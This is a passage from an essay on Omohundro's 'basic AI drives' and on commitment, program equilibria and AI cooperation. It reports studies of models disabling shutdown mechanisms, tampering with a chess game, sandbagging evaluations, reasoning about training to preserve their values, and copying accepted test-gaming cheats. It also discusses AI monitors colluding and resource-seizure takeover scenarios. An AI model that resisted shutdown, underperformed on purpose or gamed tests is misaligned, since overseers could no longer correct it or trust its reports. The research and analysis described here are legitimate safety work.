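More computing power would also let the robot play more chess, and a robot that cares only about chess does not care who owns the computers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of this for an agent in a universe divided into regions. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the region where people live. If taking that region's resources yields more than it uses up, and the surplus lets the agent do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan includes taking them. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

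Their toy example makes each region a row of ones and zeros. The agent wants ones, and it can destroy a digit to get the energy for flipping another. It destroys nearly everything in the region it does not care about. In a region it does care about, it leaves at most one zero, which may be no better for the inhabitants. The proof assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan. The model also places the agent outside the universe it acts on, so it can represent the agent's survival only crudely. Omohundro's reasoning about resources is therefore sound for a perfect maximiser, but the proof does not show whether anyone will build something close to one.

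All of this closely follows "The Basic AI Drives". Clark lists the paper's drives as self-improvement, rationality, preserving the utility function, preventing counterfeit utility, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. Omohundro covers each of them in the talk, though he treats efficiency only as a part of self-improvement. He also predicts that the robot will copy itself but does not say why. In his 2013 version, he explains that copies are insurance against the loss of any one of them and that together they may achieve more. He called these tendencies "drives" in the paper, but in the talk he used the noun only for the pull toward cooperation.

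### From chess programs to general agents

No ordinary chess program has ever resisted being switched off. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 critique by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, argues that this is because a chess program searches only chess moves, so its goal has no meaning outside the game. Unplugging is not a chess move, and more computing power would not make it one. The critique says that supposing a program might search a wider space begs the question, and that anyone who teaches chess to an armed drone should not be surprised if it shoots its opponent.

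This refutes Omohundro's remark that a robot built like "most systems" of 2008 would resist being switched off, but not his argument about a robot that can reason about plugs and owners, which the drone example more or less supports. Developers have since built systems with very wide search spaces. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked language models to beat a strong chess program, and some of them tampered with the game instead of outplaying it. Later that year, it reported that several models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when instructed to leave it alone. How often they did so depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

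Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on a test to avoid losing abilities that it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptive it was. This fits Omohundro's reasoning fairly well, since his robot also has a single goal that somebody gave it. The finding is weaker evidence about models that nobody has told to pursue a single goal.

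The newest evidence concerns goals that models picked up in training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasons about how its actions might shape future models, for example that misbehaving now could make misbehavior more likely later. It does this although nothing in the test mentions training. Their best guess is that this grew out of the model's earlier habit of working out what training would reward. GLM-5.3 protects goals it thinks its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

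For Omohundro's robot, protecting its goal and protecting itself go together, because it can't play chess if it is switched off. In GLM-5.3, the two do not go together. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes output from GLM-5.3 that describes resistance to shutdown as a pattern that "must NOT be reinforced". If a model's values include accepting shutdown, its drive to preserve those values works against its drive to preserve itself.

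N8 Programs also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes chooses the answer it expects training to reward, apparently to keep its values from changing. Someone who saw only the answer could not tell this from plain reward-seeking. The evidence in both cases is what the models wrote while reasoning, which may not be what caused their behaviour. Still, some machines now consider how changes to themselves might affect their goals, as Omohundro predicted in 2008.

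### A machine that stops after a year

Omohundro next tried to design a machine that was clever but certainly harmless, which he expected to be trivial. The machine would run on particular hardware for one year, then play the world champion and turn itself off. Its utility function would assign very low utility to leaving that hardware or running past the year.

Carl Shulman found the flaw, and according to McCluskey it helped to turn Omohundro away from building intelligent software. When the time comes to switch off, the machine cannot be certain that it should. The champion may have been an impostor, the match may have taken place in a simulation, or the year may not be over. If stopping by mistake would be bad enough, even a small doubt could justify staying on to check, and the checking could use up all the resources in the universe. Omohundro added reasons to doubt our picture of reality,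 such as dark matter and the conflict between quantum theory and general relativity. (He also mentioned experiments in which people's intentions seem to affect random number generators. Three laboratories tried to repeat the best-known of these and reported in 2000 that they had failed.)

He gave no figures, but it is easy to see what the objection requires. Let *p* be the chance that stopping is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, and *C* the penalty for wrongly staying on. Stopping has an expected loss of *pL* and staying on has one of (1 − *p*)*C*, so the machine stays on when

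*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If *p* is 0.000001 and *C* is 1, *L* has to be about a million for the machine to stay on. If the designer caps *L* at 1,000, the machine switches off unless the probability of a mistake is above about one in a thousand. If overrunning is as bad as missing the match, it switches off unless that probability is above one half. Omohundro did make overrunning terrible, so the machine he described might well have stopped on time. Shulman's objection is decisive only if the possible loss is unlimited, or at least enormous compared with the penalty.

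Unlimited losses cause a worse problem. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) proved that if an agent gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment and has an unbounded utility function, the expected utility of every action is undefined. The proof relies on assumptions, one of which he thought perhaps "not-so-plausible". An agent like this would have no best action, so its designer needs to bound its utility function in any case.

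The penalty also needs careful design. If it grows slowly from zero, one more second adds almost nothing to it, so the machine can still gain by running a quick check, and then another. If it is a single fixed sum, a machine that has already overrun faces no further penalty for continuing. A safer penalty would start large and keep growing.

### No reward in the wrong world

Omohundro tried a different fix, giving the machine no utility if the world is not the way we think it is. The machine then loses no utility if it stops by mistake, so *L* is zero and it switches off. But it also has no reason to find out whether it is mistaken.

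Suppose the match is worth 100 if the world is as the machine expects, and everything is worth 0 if it is not. If *p* is the probability that the world is not as expected, the machine's expected utility without checking is (1 − *p*) × 100. Suppose also that checking reduces the utility of the match by 1. If the world is as expected, the machine then does what it would have done anyway and gets 99, and if not, it gets 0 whatever it does. Its expected utility with checking is therefore (1 − *p*) × 99, which is lower for any *p* below 1. Even a machine that is 99% sure it is in the wrong world does better by not checking, with an expected utility of 1 instead of 0.99. Omohundro compared this to the choice of pills in *The Matrix*, between a pleasant illusion and an unpleasant truth.

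He found it disturbing that a system's desires "might affect the way it updates its beliefs", but in this example they don't. If the machine happens to see a newspaper with the wrong date, it uses Bayes' theorem and becomes more doubtful, as any other rational agent would. Its utility function changes only how much it values information. It can be 99% sure that it is in the wrong world and still plan only for the other 1%, because nothing it does in the wrong world affects its utility.

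That is still a dangerous way to build a machine, because the machine would treat any action that is harmless in the expected world as safe, even if the action would be disastrous in every other. The designer also has to decide what "the way we think it is" covers. If it covers all of current physics, which surely contains mistakes, the machine may conclude that it gets nothing whatever happens, and so has no reason to switch itself off either.

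## Whether rational machines would cooperate

Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal against almost every change, but he thought a rational machine might give itself a new desire to influence how others treat it. His example was the threat "If you steal from me, I'm going to hurt you back." Once the theft has happened, hitting back puts the victim in more danger and recovers nothing, so a rational victim will not do it. A thief who knows this will ignore the threat. The victim needs a commitment, a step that binds it to a later action it would otherwise have no reason to take. Omohundro mentioned an invading army that burns its own ships, and a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out the window. Anger may be a natural commitment, because an angry person enjoys revenge enough to accept the danger.

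A machine could get the same effect by adding a term to its utility function that rewards retribution, an idea Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman. Suppose a thief can take computing time worth 3 units from a robot, and retaliating would take 1 unit from the robot and 5 from the thief. The robot now gives itself 2 units of utility for punishing a thief. Punishing is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 to the robot, so the thief can expect 3 − 5 = −2 from stealing and does not steal. By its old utility function, the robot avoids losing 3 units and gives up nothing. If someone steals anyway, the robot loses 4 units instead of 3, so the change is worthwhile only if it deters more than a quarter of thieves.

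### Proving that the threat is real

The thief also has to believe the threat. With these numbers, stealing is a bad bet only if the robot is more than 60% likely to retaliate. Omohundro saw that the robot's best secret strategy is to display a vengeful utility function and hide its real one elsewhere, which would deter thieves without committing it to fight. But thieves can work this out too, and if they think most such displays are fake, a robot that really has changed its goals won't deter them either.

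Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, described a subtler trick, in which the machine really does change its goals but first hides a virus that will later change them back. Reverting would conflict with the machine's new goals, so it would have to keep searching itself for traps left by its earlier self.

In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, J. Storrs Hall doubted that a taste for revenge could bind a self-improving AI, because the AI could always edit the emotion out. But a machine that really values revenge would judge that edit by its current goals, as the chess robot does, and would usually refuse. Hall argues more convincingly that a police force does the same job as revenge with fewer resources.

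Commitments do not always lead to peace. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that has made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, as Miller and colleagues noted, but two such agents will get nothing. A blackmailer could use the same method to make its threats believable. Omohundro presented retribution as a way to "get along more peaceably", but this works only if the machines commit themselves to defence.

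### Programs that read each other

Omohundro suggested that AIs, unlike humans, might be able to overcome the problem of hidden utility functions by showing their source code and proving how they would behave. If they did not want to reveal everything, they could build a proxy, similar to an escrow agent, whose code both sides could inspect. He thought this might solve some prisoner's dilemmas.

He gave no details, but Moshe Tennenholtz had worked out the basic theory in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues explain the idea with the prisoner's dilemma in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). The same reasoning applies to the two spear-makers, who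 get 1 each if both work and 0 each if both hide.

Tennenholtz's program, now called CliqueBot, chooses to work if the other program is an exact copy of itself and to hide otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 1. If A switches to any other program, B's CliqueBot hides, and A gets 0 by hiding or −1 by working. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable even if the players meet only once.

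CliqueBot is brittle, because a single extra space in the other program makes it hide. A more flexible program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will work. It works only if it finds one and otherwise hides, so nobody can exploit it.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can therefore establish that the statement is true if it is provable. Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement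 itself, so the proof exists and both programs find it.

The same logic can lead two programs to hide even when they look friendlier than DupocBot. If each program works unless it finds a proof that the other will hide, the argument applies to the statement "both programs hide", and both hide. People who read an AI's source code might therefore easily misjudge how it will treat others.

Omohundro's proxy avoids much of this difficulty. Suppose the spear-makers can let a program they have both inspected decide for them. If both sign up, the program makes both of them work, and if only one does, it makes that one hide. Signing up is then never worse than refusing, and it is better whenever the other spear-maker signs up. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language models, includes mediators of this kind.

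The proxy also helps with a problem Omohundro did not mention, which is that an AI may not run the code it shows. If both sides control the computer that runs the proxy, neither can swap the program. But the proxy can bind only the resources they have given it, and an AI could keep an army elsewhere.

An AI may also have good reasons for secrecy. Miller and colleagues imagine a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. A defender who cannot lie will announce a strong castle, so silence reveals a weak one. If the castle is worth 100 untouched, 90 after a raid and 0 destroyed, an honest defender averages 50. A known liar gets 90, because the attacker learns nothing from the liar's claims and stays unsure.

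### Tests with readable strategies

Practice has lagged behind the theory. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played randomly (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Language models have since made code much easier to interpret. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time.

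They also had a language model write programs for repeated games, instructing it to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to deceive when that helped. They then calculated which kinds of program would spread if successful programs multiplied. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive kind. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the programs written only to maximise score displaced both. Readable code made cooperation possible in these games but did not guarantee it.

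Glass replaced programs with strategies written in plain English. After a language model reads both players' strategies, one player either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. Among nine strategies, the one that always took came last, and the one that always shared came second to last. The winner shared with exactly those who would share with it. The runner-up refused to share with anyone who was generous to exploiters. The game favours cooperation, since receiving one share makes up for giving about five, but the behaviour it rewards is closer to careful bargaining than to kindness.

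Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about each other and found that cooperation generally increased with transparency. They regard this as a danger, because AIs that are supposed to check one another could cooperate against the people relying on the checks. This is a serious problem for Omohundro's earlier plan to have AIs police other AIs, because police and offender can make a deal more easily when they can read each other's code better.

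### Whether cooperation makes machines moral

Omohundro did not claim that rationality makes machines cooperate. He warned that without very careful design "we end up with a kind of sociopathic entity," though he never said outright that designers must build in altruism. Even human sociopaths can keep bargains. In a May 2009 talk, Omohundro distinguished two routes to cooperation. Designers can give machines cooperative goals, or they can write social contracts for machines that lack them. He later noted that purely destructive agents are especially hard to bargain with, because they want little that anyone could offer them.

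Hall was more hopeful, partly because he believed people have become better by becoming smarter. He also argued that AIs could live indefinitely, so they would have more to lose from a bad reputation. And they could gain from trading with us however productive they became. In his example, you can make 8 widgets or 4 "doohickeys" an hour, and your neighbour Joe can make 1 of either. If you give Joe 12 widgets for 8 doohickeys, you save half an hour and he saves four hours.

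The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that you cannot take Joe's workshop. Half an hour is worth 4 widgets to you, but if you were a machine that could run a copy of itself on Joe's resources for an eight-hour day, you would gain 64. So trade protects Joe only if something else protects his property. Hall wanted designers to give AIs a conscience and called an AI without one a "superhuman psychopath", so he and Omohundro disagreed less about design than about what would happen afterwards.

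An AI that might lose a fight has a reason to cooperate even if it is not moral, and Shulman suggested strengthening that reason. Designers could build systems whose wants take few resources to satisfy, and people could commit to treating cooperative systems well. If the chess robot's owners raised their offer from 60,000 games to 90,000, the robot would need a 90% chance of winning, rather than 60%, to justify a fight. But the robot has to believe the offer, and humans cannot show their source code to prove they mean it. Courts and contracts would have to make the promise credible, and a machine might reasonably doubt that they would protect it.

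Miller and colleagues argue that an AI that depends on others may come to care about them. A machine that cares only about making paperclips, and believes its programmers may switch it off, might really start to value what they want, because a promise alone would not convince them. This goes against a strong form of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Miller and colleagues accept the thesis for an AI so powerful that it can ignore everyone else, which is the case people fear most.

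Goals that change through bargaining can also change for the worse. In another of their examples, the paperclip machine allies itself with a machine that wants thumbtacks, and both agree to value the two products equally. A stronger machine that wants more thumbtacks and fewer paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They give in because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first machine now wants fewer paperclips, after two changes that each looked rational at the time. A machine designed to care about human welfare could lose that goal in the same way. It could protect itself by accepting only changes that its original goal would also favour, but allies would then trust it less.

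Extreme competition would erode every AI's original goal. Suppose many AIs can barely survive, and each gets more resources the more its utility function values being a good ally or a frightening enemy. Any AI that keeps a little more of its original goal than its rivals will die, so the survivors will keep almost none of theirs. The argument assumes that the AIs all have the same technology and cannot agree to limit the competition. Omohundro's idea of readable code might help them agree.

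### How language models treat each other

So far, how much language models cooperate seems to depend heavily on who made them. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), models in groups of their own kind could contribute to a common pot, but nobody enforced contributions. Claude cooperated every time, DeepSeek 64% of the time and Qwen never. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), each of the twelve models either cooperated far more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma or did not cooperate at all. The models faced the same payoffs, so a theory based only on rational self-interest cannot explain the difference.

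Other agents' behaviour can also affect whether an agent cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass the test and told agents to report a problem they could not solve. When working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see each other's earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

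An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when it did not. These results come from one OpenAI model. Several other models also copied cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

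These agents were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because cheating did not harm their teammates. They seem to have copied a method that worked and, at least in part, to have taken its acceptance as permission. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task, so it is unclear how common this is elsewhere. Still, Omohundro expected visibility to make both people and machines behave better, and here it spread bad behaviour. Claude's results support his view that design matters, since a well-trained agent can watch others cheat without joining in.

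### Three challenges

Omohundro ended the talk with three challenges. The most basic is to stop machines from pursuing a goal to extremes, such as turning the universe into a chess player or using up everything in it to investigate reality.

Machines that do only what their owners want could still cause wars. A country that gets a powerful weapon before its rivals may be tempted to strike first and dominate the world. Retribution does not help much, because it deters an attacker only if the victim will survive to carry it out. Omohundro said that people would need a cooperative and peaceful "social infrastructure" but did not describe one.

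Omohundro's last challenge remains even if people solve the other two. Machines will provide economic services, and competition between extremely powerful economic agents could overwhelm the things people value. This could happen even if nobody loses control of a machine or starts a war.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed a similar worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, and people will have less power to correct them. Omohundro mentioned only economic competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. For instance, a state that no longer needs its citizens' taxes has less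 reason to protect them from companies that no longer need their labour.

Their argument also exposes a weakness in the special rights that Omohundro proposed for humans in 2007, since the institutions enforcing those rights might stop depending on humans. Readable code would not solve this, because it lets parties who can benefit each other trust each other but gives nobody a reason to cooperate with people who have nothing to offer.

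### From distraction to proof

Omohundro returned to cooperation in several talks in January and February 2009, in which he considered entities that can redesign their own bodies. An entity that lived alone would make itself compact and efficient, but rivals would make themselves so complicated that others would waste resources trying to understand them. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste would give everyone a reason to make peace.

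Omohundro also thought the weak might be able to live alongside the strong, because setting a problem is often much easier than solving it. Each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so ten more digits cancel out a thousandfold advantage in computing power. This protects secrets well, but an attacker can destroy something without understanding it. The plan also conflicts with his earlier one, since an AI that shows its code gives up the protection of being hard to understand. A proxy that reveals only a few promises might provide some of the benefits of both plans.

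His talks in 2010 and 2011 drew on another source of cooperation, the limits of computation. Suppose the spear-makers know they will meet exactly 1,000 times. Each does best by hiding on the last day, which leaves no reason to work the day before, and so on back to the first. The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can survive if the players are machines with limited memory. In the simplest case, they cannot count to 1,000 and so do not know which day is the last. Such cooperation would be fragile among machines that can improve themselves, because they could add memory.

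By 2011, Omohundro was putting more weight on mathematical proof. He wanted to begin with deliberately limited systems that would provably run only on specified hardware and shut down under specified conditions. These limits are almost the same as those in his failed 2008 design for a machine that stops after a year. He had then tried to give the machine the goal of obeying them, but now he wanted a proof that it could not break them. The limited systems would help design more powerful ones, a plan he called "Safe-AI Scaffolding".

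He and the physicist Max Tegmark took this further in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They proposed that AIs should write software together with a proof that it meets human requirements, and that special hardware should run only software with such a proof. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but a simple program can check it, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it. Neural networks are hard to prove things about, so Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. That would also make it far easier for AIs to show each other their code, as he had imagined in 2008. In 2024 he joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a paper that set out a general framework for such guarantees.

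Omohundro acknowledged the main weakness in 2012, when he wrote that proofs about hardware and software "are only as good as the models." A proof that a machine will stop after a year assumes that its chips behave as their designers think. Someone also has to write down the machine's restrictions, which is fairly easy for "run only on this computer" but very hard for "do not harm people". Writing a safe utility function involves the same difficulty.
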